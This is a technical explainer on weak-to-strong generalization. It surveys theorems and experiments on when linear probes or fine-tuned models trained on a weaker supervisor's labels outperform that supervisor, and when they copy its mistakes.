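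All three terms are accuracies on hard questions. "Easy" and "hard" describe the training questions, and "unsupervised" means the same model's zero-shot accuracy, with no labelled examples. In-context learning recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. QLoRA was also in that range on three of the four datasets, and Hase and colleagues describe the result as robust across training methods, including probes.

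This suggests that a linear probe can find a direction that works on hard questions without correct labels for them. It doesn't show that probes match QLoRA, because each method is scored relative to its own ceiling.

Hase and colleagues also used probes to test noisy labels. They assumed that hard questions are mislabelled twice as often as easy ones and trained probes on each kind. Once the error rate reached 10% for easy questions and 20% for hard ones, the probe trained on easy questions did better on hard test questions. The same could be true of weak labels, in which case dropping hard examples may improve results on hard questions, even though those examples resemble the test questions more closely. But the experiment used a fixed error rate for each kind of question, whereas a weak supervisor's mistakes follow patterns that a strong model may be able to learn.

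The captured share depends on the baseline from which gains are measured. Hase and colleagues used the strong model's own zero-shot accuracy, because in their experiments it was far higher than the accuracy of a weaker model trained on labels. In the earlier invented example, the supervisor scores 60%, the weak-label probe 66% and weak-label fine-tuning 72%, so the probe captures 6/12, or 50%, of the gain over the supervisor. If the strong model already scores 65% with a plain prompt and no labels, the probe improves on that score by only one point and fine-tuning by seven, so the probe's share is 1/7, or 14%.

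Part of the gain attributed to weak labels may have been available without any labels. Burns and colleagues found that their largest students could match or beat ordinary weak-label fine-tuning after seeing only a few weakly labelled examples in the prompt. Neither their chart of the five conditions nor EleutherAI's probe comparison includes the strong model's zero-shot accuracy, so neither shows how much of the gain depended on the labels.

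## Why can a probe be more accurate than the labels it was trained on?

A linear probe has to give similar scores to examples with similar activations. Suppose 100 positive film reviews have almost identical activations, and the supervisor labels 80 of them positive and 20 negative. No probe can reproduce that split, so the best fit gives every review about an 80% probability of being positive. The probe then classifies all 100 correctly, even though a fifth of its labels were wrong. Where the supervisor is usually wrong, the same averaging makes the probe less accurate than its labels. With 20 positive labels and 80 negative ones, it would get all 100 reviews wrong.

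Several theorems give conditions under which averaging helps on balance. The simplest applies to probes that cannot express the supervisor's mistakes, while others cover probes that could fit every label.

### A geometric argument

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur proved a result for tasks where the answer is a number, such as a molecule's solubility. Let $g(x)$ be the correct answer for input $x$ and $f(x)$ the supervisor's answer. Let $V$ be the set of all functions that the probe can express, which means every weighted sum of the strong model's activations plus a constant. The distance between two functions is their average squared difference over all inputs:

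$$D(u,v) = \mathbb{E}\big[(u(x)-v(x))^2\big]$$

The supervisor's error is then $D(f,g)$. With unlimited data, training finds the function $p$ in $V$ closest to $f$. This $p$ is the projection of the supervisor onto $V$, like the point on a floor directly below a lamp. The distance $D(p,f)$ is the misfit, which measures how much the trained probe still disagrees with its supervisor.

The theorem assumes that the truth $g$ lies in $V$ and that $V$ is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in $V$ is also in $V$. Linear functions meet the second condition. The conclusion is

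$$D(p,g) \le D(f,g) - D(p,f)$$

In words, the probe's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The proof takes three steps:

1. Write $g-f$ as $(g-p)+(p-f)$, then square it and average over inputs. This gives $D(f,g) = D(p,g) + D(p,f) + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(g-p)(p-f)]$. The theorem follows if the last term is not negative.
2. Move the probe a small step toward the truth, to $p_t = p + t(g-p)$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. Since $V$ is convex and contains both $p$ and $g$, it also contains $p_t$. No function in $V$ is closer to $f$ than $p$ is, so $D(p_t,f) \ge D(p,f)$.
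3. Expanding the left side gives $D(p,f) + 2t\,\mathbb{E}[(g-p)(p-f)] + t^2 D(p,g)$. Subtract $D(p,f)$ from both sides and divide by $t$. What remains is $2\,\mathbb{E}[(g-p)(p-f)] + t\,D(p,g) \ge 0$. This holds for every positive $t$, however small, so the expectation cannot be negative.

If the weights can be any size, moving the probe a small step away from the truth also keeps it in $V$. The last term in step 1 is then exactly zero by the same argument, so the gain equals the misfit.

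For example, if a task has only two inputs, each function is a point whose coordinates are its answers to them. The probe can give any answer to the first input but always answers 0 to the second, so $V$ is the horizontal axis. The truth is at (3,0) and the supervisor is at (1,2). For simplicity, we add up the squared differences instead of averaging them.

The supervisor's error is $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$. The point on the axis closest to the supervisor is (1,0), so the misfit is $2^2 = 4$. The probe's error is also $2^2 = 4$, which equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The probe can't represent the supervisor's mistake on the second input, so it reproduces only the mistake on the first. If the supervisor had been at (1,0), the misfit would have been zero and the probe would have copied it.

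### Testing the assumptions

Charikar and colleagues also proved a version of the theorem for probes trained on limited data, as real probes are. Its bound is looser by terms that shrink with the fourth root of the number of weak labels, so halving those terms takes 16 times as many labels. The misfit also has to be measured on fresh examples, because an overfitted probe can have zero misfit on its training labels.

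The assumption most likely to fail is that the probe can represent the truth. Suppose the truth in the two-dimensional example moves to (3,2) while the supervisor stays at (1,2). The supervisor now matches the truth on the second input, and its error is 4. The probe still ends up at (1,0), so its error is $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$. The misfit is still 4, but the probe's error is now 4 higher than the supervisor's.

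For a linear probe with unlimited data and no limit on its weights, the trade-off has an exact form. Split every function into a part that the probe can express and a remainder at right angles to it. The probe copies the supervisor's expressible part, including its mistakes, and drops the remainder. So

$$\text{gain} = \text{supervisor's error in the remainder} - \text{true-label probe's error}$$

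A probe trained on a weak supervisor's labels can have trouble beating the supervisor's accuracy if the probe can reproduce most of the supervisor's mistakes. This can happen even when the supervisor is much less accurate than a probe trained on true labels.

Probes trained on true labels averaged only 72% accuracy in the language-model experiments of Burns and colleagues. The theorem concerns squared error, not accuracy, but an error rate this high means that a linear readout cannot represent the truth exactly. Charikar and colleagues' second theorem covers this case by adding a term proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best possible readout. Even an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 adds a term proportional to 0.1, which could easily be larger than the misfit.

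Regularisation can cause the same problem. A penalty on large weights effectively restricts $V$ to functions with weights below some size. The restricted set is still convex, but it may no longer include the true function.

### Gain and misfit in experiments

Charikar and colleagues tested the theorem by comparing the gain with the misfit. In their synthetic experiments, a random five-layer network defined the true features. They pretrained a two-layer network for the supervisor and an eight-layer network for the strong model, froze both, and fitted linear heads on 100 new tasks. The gain was almost equal to the misfit, both when the strong model had the true features and when it only approximated them. The gain and misfit stayed close when they added a nonlinear function after the linear head, which makes $V$ non-convex.

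They found a similar pattern on real data. Small transformers supervised MolBERT on three sets of molecular properties, small BERT models supervised a larger one on scoring school essays, and several French language models supervised a larger one on rating reviews of public services. The agreement was weaker in some cases. On ESOL, a set of solubility measurements, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was −0.89 for the largest supervisor, although no model can have a negative error. The probe's actual error was 1.39, so the terms the simple theorem omits were large.

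When the eight-layer synthetic network supervised the two-layer one, the misfit matched the student's loss in accuracy instead of its gain, as in the example with the truth at (3,2). The same thing happened with the original roles when Charikar and colleagues cut the pretraining data from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each to 5 tasks with 250 each. The eight-layer network then learned worse features than the two-layer one, which made it the weaker model despite its size.

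The misfit between a probe's predictions and its weak labels is easy to measure without true labels. A large misfit can mean that the probe has dropped its supervisor's mistakes or that it has dropped correct answers. Concluding that the probe has corrected its supervisor therefore requires other evidence that the strong model's features suit the task.

### From squared error to classification

Probes for yes/no questions usually minimise cross-entropy, not squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the theorem to classification in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. They used Bregman divergences, a family of loss functions that obey a version of the same projection inequality. The member they needed is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probabilities $u$ and $v$:

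$$\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,v) = u\log\frac{u}{v} + (1-u)\log\frac{1-u}{1-v}$$

The extension requires a different loss from the one normally used to train probes. Ordinary cross-entropy training minimises KL(label ‖ probe), while the theorem requires the probe to minimise the reverse, KL(probe ‖ label). If the weak label is 99% and the probe's output is 60%, the ordinary version is 0.46 and the reversed one is 1.18, so the reversed loss penalises the probe more for an uncertain output on a confident label. The reversed loss also requires soft labels, because with a hard label of 0 or 1 it is infinite for any probe output strictly between 0 and 1.

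The other obstacle is that the set of logistic probes is not convex. A logistic probe passes its weighted sum through an S-shaped curve, and the average of two such curves is generally not another one. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore trained a weighted mixture of $k$ logistic heads. For yes/no tasks, this adds an error term proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$ to the inequality. With $c$ classes, the term is proportional to $\sqrt{c/k}$, so the guarantee is poor for ImageNet's 1,000 classes with a mixture of 100 heads.

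In their experiments with GPT-2 models, larger strong models had a larger misfit and a lower test loss on all four language datasets. On ImageNet, a mixture of heads on DINO ViT-B/8 was more accurate than the single-head probe of Burns and colleagues, which reached 64.2%. However, the improvement in loss was consistently smaller than the misfit, although the theorem implies it should be at least as large, apart from the error term.

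Mulgund and Pabbaraju attributed much of the shortfall to the theorem's assumption that the heads can express the truth, which did not fully hold. Even heads trained on true labels had a noticeable test loss. When they replaced the correct answers with the predictions of the best true-label heads, the gain came much closer to the misfit. This supports their explanation, but it measures progress toward a target chosen because the heads can express it. On the real answers, the theorem predicted the trend correctly but overstated the gain.

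Even a perfect match would be a statement about loss, not accuracy.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed the assumptions that $V$ is convex and contains the truth. Instead of studying one fixed supervisor, they averaged over all the supervisors and students that random variation in data and training could have produced. For squared error, their bound is

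$$\mathbb{E}[D(p,g)] \le \mathbb{E}[D(f,g)] - \mathbb{E}[D(p,f)] + R, \qquad R = 2\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[D(p,g)]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[D(p,\bar f)]}$$

where $\bar f$ is the average of all the supervisors that could have led to the student $p$. If the student matches that average, $R$ is zero and the full misfit counts as gain.

Suppose the truth is at (3,0) in the two-dimensional setting, and the supervisor is equally likely to be at (3,2) or (3,−2). The probe lands at (3,0) either way. This is also the average of the two supervisors, so $R$ is zero and the bound guarantees a gain of 4. If the supervisor is instead fixed at (1,2), the average is the supervisor itself. $R$ is then 8, twice the misfit, and the bound cannot show the gain that the projection theorem proves. This version is therefore useful when supervisors' mistakes vary at random between training runs, and much less useful for mistakes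 that every supervisor would make. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the average supervisor usually can't be computed directly.

### Probes that fit every wrong label

All of these arguments require the probe to disagree with the weak labels on some new examples, but it can still fit the labels it was trained on. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai described a linear classifier that fits every weak training label exactly, including the wrong ones, and still approaches perfect accuracy on new examples. Statisticians call this benign overfitting.

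In this setup, the features are random numbers with a bell-shaped distribution, and the strong model has far more features than training examples. A few directions in its feature space have high variance, and very many have low variance. The true label depends only on the sign of the feature in one high-variance direction. The supervisor uses a subset of the same features, in which the important directions stand out less. It trains on a small set of true labels, and its accuracy approaches 50% as the problem grows. It then labels a much larger set of examples, and the strong model learns the smallest weights that reproduce all of those labels.

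A student probe can be more accurate than its supervisor's labels because those labels still agree with the truth very slightly more often than chance. Over many examples, that agreement adds up in the high-variance direction. The student also fits the supervisor's mistakes, but it does so by spreading tiny weights over a huge number of low-variance directions, whose contributions mostly cancel out on a new example.

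Wu and Sahai write the student's score on a new example as $S\,x_* + C\,z$. Here $x_*$ is the feature that determines the true label, $z$ is independent noise, $S$ measures how much of the signal survived training, and $C$ measures the contamination from everything else. With both $x_*$ and $z$ scaled to have a variance of 1, the student's accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{S}{C}\right)$$

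The accuracy is 53% if the signal is a tenth as strong as the contamination, 75% if they are equally strong, and 90% if the signal is three times as strong.

In the theorem, the student's accuracy tends to 100% if the number of weak labels is above a certain threshold, and to 50% if it is below. The threshold is higher if the supervisor's features emphasize the important directions less. In some cases the same strong model would do no better than guessing if it trained only on the supervisor's small set of true labels, so a large number of very poor labels can be more useful than a few perfect ones.

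The theorem also sets an upper limit on the number of weak labels. Wu and Sahai expect a student trained by gradient descent to imitate its supervisor once the labels far outnumber the features. This agrees with the projection argument, because their student can express the supervisor's function exactly. With unlimited data, the closest function in $V$ would be the supervisor itself, with no misfit and no gain. A probe on a few thousand activations could be below or above the limit, depending on whether it has a few hundred weak labels or tens of thousands.

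The jump from guessing to perfect accuracy occurs only in the idealised model, in the limit of infinitely large problems, and requires the true label to line up exactly with a high-variance direction. Wu and Sahai say that real tasks rarely have this alignment, and that accuracy would then rise from one intermediate level to another. Their result shows that a probe that fits all its labels can still be useful, but it doesn't predict how much accuracy a particular probe will gain.

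### Stopping training early

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, criticised the projection theorems for relying on a student that cannot express its supervisor's function. Such a student might differ from its supervisor without being stronger. This objection is weaker for probes on language models, where a linear readout usually can't reproduce a fine-tuned supervisor and the strong model is clearly more capable for other reasons. But it led them to study a student that is clearly stronger than its supervisor.

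Both of their models are two-layer networks with a random, frozen first layer. Training changes only the second layer, so each model is a linear readout of fixed features, much like a probe. The supervisor has relatively few features and the best possible readout of them. The student has far more, infinitely many in most of the proofs, and could copy the supervisor exactly. It starts from zero and learns from the supervisor's labels by gradient descent. After training for a time $t$, its prediction is

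$$s_t(x) = \sum_k \big(1-e^{-\mu_k t}\big)\,c_k\,e_k(x)$$

The functions $e_k$ are fixed patterns over the inputs, and $c_k$ is the amount of pattern $k$ in the supervisor's answers. The student learns pattern $k$ at speed $\mu_k$, which is highest for the patterns its features represent most strongly. Medvedev and colleagues assume that the truth contains only fast patterns. The supervisor has too few features to represent those patterns cleanly, so its answers also contain slow patterns that are absent from the truth. A student that stops training at the right time has learned nearly all of the fast patterns and little of the slow ones.

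For example, let the truth be one fast pattern with coefficient 1. The supervisor has this pattern with coefficient 0.9 and a slow pattern with coefficient 0.3, so its error is $0.1^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.10$. If the student learns the fast pattern at speed 1 and the slow one at speed 0.01, then by time 5 it has learned 99% of the supervisor's fast part and 5% of its slow part. If it stops there, its error is about 0.011. By time 1,000 it has learned both parts almost completely, and its error is back to 0.10.

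Medvedev and colleagues proved that, if training stops at a suitable time, the student's error in linear networks with a particular distribution of inputs shrinks roughly as $L^2$, where $L$ is the supervisor's error. For networks with the ReLU activation function, it shrinks at least as fast as about $L^{1.49}$, provided that a widely used approximation about random features holds. In simulations, the exponents were 2.03 for linear networks and 1.85 for ReLU networks. The proven rates ignore constants and slowly growing factors, but they imply that the PGR, calculated from squared errors, approaches 1 as the supervisor improves.

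They also proved a limit on the gain. Scale the task so that always answering zero gives an error of 1. Then, whatever the stopping time, the student's error is at least

$$\frac{\big(\sqrt{1+3L}-\sqrt{1-L}\big)^2}{4} \;\ge\; \frac{3}{4}L^2$$

When the supervisor's error is 0.10, the student's error is at least 0.009, so the student in the example was close to the lowest possible error. When the supervisor's error is 0.90, the student's error is at least 0.65.

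The example also shows roughly where the limit comes from. A supervisor with too few features underestimates the truth, so its answers contain only 0.9 of the correct pattern. Stopping early can remove the slow pattern, but it can't restore the missing tenth. This leaves an error of $0.1^2$, the square of the supervisor's error. A chain of students, each learning from the one before, faces a similar limit of $L^2/4$ however long it is. Burns and colleagues built such a chain by bootstrapping through models of intermediate size, but Medvedev and colleagues' proof may not apply to full fine-tuning.

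This differs from Wu and Sahai's result, where a supervisor barely better than chance produces a nearly perfect student, because the two results use different scores. Medvedev and colleagues measure squared error, which is high if the student's answers have the right sign but are far too small. Wu and Sahai count a prediction as correct if it has the right sign. A student that outputs 1% of the true value for every input has a squared error of 0.98 and an accuracy of 100%.

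Whether early stopping helps a real probe this much depends on whether the correct answers are among its fast patterns. A penalty on large weights also suppresses slow patterns, and EleutherAI got only limited benefit from heavier penalties. This suggests that on many tasks the correct answers are partly in the slow patterns. The proofs also choose the stopping time using facts about the task that an experimenter with only weak labels would not know.

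### Labels with a lasting bias

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, reached a more negative conclusion. They treat a language model as a mixture of hidden concepts, such as personas, each with its own way of answering. The strong model gives good answers within each concept but mixes the concepts in the wrong proportions, while the weak supervisor has the proportions the developers want but gives biased answers within each concept.

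They then fit a student to a blend of the strong model's original outputs and the weak labels. Both sources contain errors, and the student does not converge to the truth even with unlimited data. Label refinement has the same problem in their framework. This method prompts the strong model with some weak labels to write better ones, but the model generally still gives some weight to the wrong concepts.

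An idealised procedure does converge, under further assumptions that make the concepts distinguishable. It estimates the proportions from the weak labels and takes the answers within each concept from the strong model. Somerstep and colleagues use it to show that the weak labels and the strong model together contain enough information to recover the truth, and that ordinary training on weak labels does not use that information. They don't propose it as a practical method for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

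This is compatible with the positive theorems, most of which guarantee only that the student will be better than its supervisor. In the two-dimensional example, the probe has an error of 4, compared with the supervisor's 8, but it stays at (1,0) however many labels it gets. In the concept framework, the student can also easily copy the supervisor's bias, because the supervisor's answers come from a function the student can express. By the projection argument, a student trained only on those answers with unlimited data fits them exactly, so its misfit is zero and it doesn't improve on the supervisor.

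The student model in Wu and Sahai's proof can also represent its supervisor's mistakes, but it has a limited number of labels, and its features strongly emphasise the true direction. In Medvedev and colleagues' proof, training stops before the student fits the mistakes. Neither proof covers a bias in the directions the student learns first.

Somerstep and colleagues tested their framework by teaching GPT-4o-mini a persona from the outputs of four smaller models. Training directly on these outputs made its answers less accurate. Refinement preserved accuracy but transferred the persona only partly, while a simple version of the idealised procedure did well on both. In similar experiments, *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) found that direct training substantially lowered the strong model's accuracy, and that the drop was larger with poorer labels.

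In the persona results, the trained models fell below the original strong model but not necessarily below the supervisor, so the results don't contradict a gain over the weak labels. The 2024 work did find that GPT-3.5 Turbo fell below its supervisor when trained directly on weak solutions to mathematical problems. All of these experiments fine-tuned a model to write whole answers. Training a linear probe leaves the strong model unchanged, so poor labels can make the probe inaccurate without damaging what the model could already do.

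## When does a probe copy the supervisor's mistakes?

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can produce students with very different errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example in which two sets of supervisors both have an average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, because the student copies only the mistakes it can express. In their simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed in random directions and 0.34 when errors had more structure.

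### Three kinds of mistakes in one experiment

Burns and colleagues built a test in which the student could imitate its supervisor exactly. They took activations for SciQ, the set of science questions, from a mid-sized model in the GPT-4 family. The supervisor was a probe that used only the first $k$ numbers of each activation vector, and the student was a probe that used all of them. The student could match any supervisor by giving the extra numbers zero weight. Burns and colleagues trained each supervisor on 10,000 examples, used it to put hard labels on another 13,000, and trained the student on those.

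The students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors, and they agreed with their supervisors on test questions far more often than the supervisors were right. On a yes/no task, this means that the students repeated some of the supervisors' mistakes. For example, if a supervisor is right 70% of the time, a perfect student would agree with it on 70% of questions, and a student that agreed on 90% would have copied at least two thirds of the supervisor's errors. Agreement fell short of 100%, probably because the students had limited data and a light penalty on their weights.

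Burns and colleagues then replaced the supervisor's mistakes with random ones, flipping enough of the true labels to match each supervisor's accuracy. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels.

In the last version, the student learned from the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features, with some labels flipped at random. The student's accuracy came close to the supervisor's accuracy without the flips. It had removed the added noise but kept the supervisor's own mistakes.

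The projection argument predicts all three results. In the first version, the closest function the probe can express is the supervisor, so the probe can't improve on it. With random flips, the probe can't predict which labels are wrong, so it averages out the errors and recovers the true answers. In the mixed version, the same averaging recovers the 300-feature supervisor's answers, including its mistakes.

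The mixed version also shows how a gain over the labels can be misleading. Suppose the 300-feature supervisor is 75% accurate, and flipping a fifth of its labels lowers their accuracy to 65%. A student can then reach 75%, ten points above its labels, without correcting any of the supervisor's mistakes.

This small experiment used one dataset and made imitation unusually easy, because the supervisor's features were a subset of the student's. Medvedev and colleagues proved that a student able to copy its supervisor can still improve if training stops at the right time. The light penalty in the SciQ experiment evidently didn't have the same effect.

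### Fine-tuning on equally inaccurate labels

The pattern of mistakes matters for fine-tuning too. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels for each dataset, all with the same error rate as the weak model. They started from true labels and flipped one of the following:

- random examples
- the longest prompts
- the shortest prompts
- the examples on which a strong model trained on true labels was least confident
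- the examples which that model got right with the most confidence

PGR varied widely between these sets and the weak model's own labels, although all had the same accuracy.

The course of training also depended on the type of label error. With the weak model's labels, the student often showed the usual early improvement and later overfitting, and the confidence loss reduced the overfitting. When the errors were on the longest prompts, the student learned them much faster. With random errors, it often kept improving throughout training. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found a similar early improvement and later decline in a mathematical model of a nonlinear student. With ample data, that student corrects label errors early on, but training for too long can then make it worse.

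Supervisor mistakes that coincide with the student's own are another problem. *SIMIT* (2026), a method for vision-language models that train on their own synthetic examples, accounts for this when measuring label quality. Random label errors do little harm up to a fairly high rate, but errors on questions the model already gets wrong reinforce its wrong answers.

Burns and colleagues also tested an extreme case in which the student could match its weak training labels by repeating a word from the prompt. They added either "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" to each prompt, depending on the weak model's prediction.

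| Training loss | Average PGR, original prompts | Average PGR, weak label in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| With confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

The strong model still had whatever knowledge let it improve on the original prompts. But copying was now easier than answering the question, and the ordinary loss did not favour answering over copying. The confidence loss still gave a worthwhile gain on several tasks, which is why its average has such a wide range.

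### Mistakes in shared features

Most supervisors fall between perfectly imitable and random. Dong and colleagues calculated how much of a supervisor's error passes to the student when the two models share some features.

In this setup, the answers are numbers and both models are linear readouts of frozen features. The supervisor trains on $n$ examples whose answers contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Either model could learn the task almost perfectly with enough data, so nearly all of the supervisor's error is variance, meaning error that would change if it trained on a different sample.

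Let $d_w$ be the number of independent directions in the weak model's features, $d_s$ the number in the strong model's, and $d_o$ the overlap between them. With $N$ weak labels and normally distributed features, the variances are

$$\text{supervisor} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n-d_w-1}\,d_w, \qquad \text{student} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n-d_w-1}\left[d_o + \frac{d_s}{N}\,(d_w-d_o)\right]$$

The student can represent the supervisor's errors in the directions the two models share, so it inherits all of the variance there. More weak labels only make it copy those errors more exactly. In directions that only the supervisor has, its errors act like random noise that the student averages out, which multiplies this part of the variance by $d_s/N$.

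Dong and colleagues' simulations used 100 strong directions and 200 weak ones. With an overlap of 10 and 1,000 weak labels, the student keeps (10 + 0.1 × 190)/200, or 14.5%, of the supervisor's variance. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Overlap | 1,000 weak labels | 10,000 weak labels | Unlimited weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 directions | 14.5% | 6% | 5% |
| 50 directions | 32.5% | 26% | 25% |
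| 90 directions | 50.5% | 46% | 45% |

Increasing the number of labels from 1,000 to 10,000 removes more than half of the remaining variance when the overlap is 10, but only about a tenth when it is 90.

When the overlap is high, it may be better to skip the supervisor and train a probe on the strong model directly with the true labels. If the supervisor trained on 401 true labels, a probe trained on the strong model with the same labels would have a third of the supervisor's variance. That is better than the student can do with an overlap of 90, but much worse than it can do with an overlap of 10 and 10,000 weak labels. In the simulations, too, the student beat its supervisor at both levels of overlap, but it beat the directly trained strong model only when the overlap was low and there weren't too many true labels.

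The formula does not cover mistakes that the supervisor would repeat every time it was retrained. When Dong and colleagues reduced the noise until it was no longer the main source of error, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor.

Their tests on real data, two with probes and one with full fine-tuning, used these models:

- **Ages from face photographs.** The student was a probe on CLIP, and the supervisors were probes on five ResNet image classifiers of different sizes.
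- **Coloured digits.** The student was a probe on DINOv2, a successor to DINO, and the supervisors were probes on four ResNets. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9.
- **Sentiment of film reviews.** The student was Electra, a language model with about 110 million parameters, and the supervisors were four smaller BERT models.

PGR tended to rise as the estimated overlap fell, but these estimates are not good evidence that shared features were the reason. The networks in the image tests have activation vectors of different lengths, and their coordinates don't correspond, so Dong and colleagues linked them with a random rotation. That rotation removes any real correspondence between the features, so the estimated overlap depends only on the dimensions.

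For the smallest ResNet in the age test, the overlap expected by chance is 443 × 194/512, or 167.9, and the published estimate is 167.6. For ResNet-50, the overlap expected by chance is 443 × 522/768, or 301.1, which equals the published estimate. The language estimate has a similar problem, because it compares sampled parameters from two networks whose parameters don't correspond either. The differences in PGR may therefore come from the supervisors' size or some other property.

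Other parts of the work provide better support. Adding random noise to the training labels raised PGR on all three tasks, as the theory predicts when variance dominates. Dong and colleagues also cite Goel and colleagues, who found in experiments a strong negative correlation between the similarity of two models and the gain from weak supervision.

### Does freezing the model protect it?

A probe can copy only the mistakes that a weighted sum of activations can reproduce. Fine-tuning doesn't have this limit, because it can build new features that predict when the supervisor will be wrong. Freezing the model should therefore prevent the probe from copying some mistakes, depending on their form.

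Suppose the activations have one direction for the correct answer and another for whether the prompt is long. A fifth of prompts are long, and "yes" and "no" are equally common at both lengths. Consider two supervisors:

- The first gives the wrong answer to every long prompt and is right otherwise, so it is 80% accurate. To copy it, a probe would have to reverse the effect of the answer direction whenever the prompt is long. A weighted sum of the two directions can't do that. The best fit ignores length, and the probe gets every answer right.
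- The second says "yes" to every long prompt and is right otherwise, so it is 90% accurate. A probe can copy it by giving length a large positive weight. With enough data it does so, and repeats every mistake.

The less accurate supervisor produces the better probe. Burns and colleagues tested labels with errors on the longest prompts. These errors are of the first kind, and fine-tuned students learned them quickly. A probe might not learn them unless the activations already contain a direction that combines length with the answer. A supervisor that relies on a shortcut, such as answering "yes" whenever the answer repeats words from the question, makes errors closer to the second kind.

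The protection could be weakest for human supervisors. Training on human text encourages a model to represent what people would say about a question, including where they tend to be wrong. Suppose the model's activations have one direction for the truth and another for what a typical rater believes, and raters are right 85% of the time. The truth direction matches 85% of the raters' labels and the belief direction matches all of them, so a probe with enough data will learn the belief direction. Freezing the model does not help, because the belief direction already existed before the probe was trained.

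Burns and colleagues list this as one reason their experiments may be too optimistic. Their strong models may have had no features for imitating a small language model, whereas future models will probably represent human behaviour prominently. They expect that if two models are equally good at a task, the one better at imitating the labels will generalize worse. The prompts that state the weak label are a crude version of this. Burns and colleagues tested these prompts with fine-tuning, but a probe would probably copy the labels too, since the activations at the end of the prompt are likely to contain the word the model has just read.

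Nobody appears to have trained a probe and a fine-tuned model on the same supervisor's labels and counted how many of the supervisor's mistakes each one repeats. Without that comparison, it's hard to say how much freezing the model's weights protects against copying those mistakes in practice.

### Spurious correlations in frozen features

A spurious correlation is a pattern that usually goes with the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it. For example, most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so a classifier can do well by using the background but fail on a duck standing in a field.

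Linear probes may be especially prone to this. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, rewrote the usual penalty on a probe's weights as

$$\lambda \sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{s_j}$$

where $s_j$ is the variance of the activations along direction $j$ and $v_j$ measures how much that direction contributes to the probe's score. For the same contribution, a direction with a variance of 25 costs only 1/25 as much as one with a variance of 1. The resulting preference for prominent directions, which can filter out some of a supervisor's mistakes, does harm if the supervisor relied on a prominent shortcut.

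In an experiment with 1,000 synthetic training examples, a misleading feature matched the label 90% of the time in training and 50% of the time in testing. Its scale was five times that of the true feature. An ordinary probe relied heavily on the misleading feature and used irrelevant noise features to fit the training examples where that feature didn't match the label. Whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance and none are correlated, gave nearly perfect test accuracy when there were fewer noise features than examples.

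This experiment used true labels. With weak labels, whitening could make the probe worse, because it also makes it easier for the probe to fit the supervisor's random mistakes using low-variance directions.

The closest test with weak labels is *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, by Liu, Dong and Lei. They looked at the share of minority examples, in which the background or another cue points to the wrong answer. This share can differ between the supervisor's training data and the data it labels for the student.

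In the mathematical model, the student can lose its entire gain, even with unlimited weak labels, if the share of minority examples in its training data differs from the share in the supervisor's. Suppose minority examples make up 40% of the supervisor's training data, 10% of the student's and 50% of the test set. If the two models represent the cue in completely different ways, the part of the supervisor's test error that comes from the cue is proportional to (0.5 − 0.4)², or 0.01. The student's is proportional to (0.1 − 0.4)², or 0.09, which is nine times as large. The supervisor makes larger errors on data whose mix is further from the one it trained on. The student's training mix is far from the supervisor's, so the student learns these larger errors and repeats them on the test set.

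The three researchers then trained probes on frozen vision models, using four image datasets and ten pairs of models. When the supervisor had trained on balanced data, raising the minority share in the student's data increased the gain in average accuracy in 36 of 40 cases. When the supervisor had trained on the original, heavily imbalanced data, balancing the student's data reduced the gain in 32 of 40. Balanced data contains more of the examples that a biased supervisor gets wrong, so the student has more mistakes to copy.

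These students inherited the supervisor's bias even though their features were frozen. But the experiments included no fine-tuned students, so they can't show whether fine-tuning would have made the students inherit more of it. There doesn't appear to be an equivalent test from 2025 or 2026 on a language model's frozen activations.

Liu, Dong and Lei also found a partial remedy that doesn't require knowing which examples are in the minority. They retrained the student on the examples where it was most confident, using a loss that gives less weight to labels to which the student assigns low probability. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. With a biased supervisor and balanced student data, the most confident examples were almost all from the majority group, and nearly all had correct weak labels. EleutherAI's attempts to filter weak labels with probes had failed on language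 tasks, possibly because the supervisor's mistakes there were not concentrated in a group identifiable from the student's confidence.

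## What does fine-tuning on weak labels add?

Students fine-tuned on weak labels are usually more accurate than linear probes trained on the same labels, even though fine-tuning can copy mistakes that a linear probe cannot represent. Changing the model's features therefore presumably helps. Burns and colleagues measured how much by fine-tuning a model on weak labels and then fitting a probe to its features with true labels.

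### The features improved more than the output

That probe averaged 78% accuracy, compared with 72% for a true-label probe on the model before fine-tuning and 82% for fine-tuning on true labels. Fine-tuning on the supervisor's flawed answers therefore closed 60% of the ten-point gap between the other two.

Since both probes learned from true labels, the fine-tuning must have made the right answers easier to read from the activations.

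The 78% probe also did noticeably better than the fine-tuned model's own answers. The model answers through a linear head that reads the same final activations, but that head was trained on weak labels, so it used only part of the improvement.

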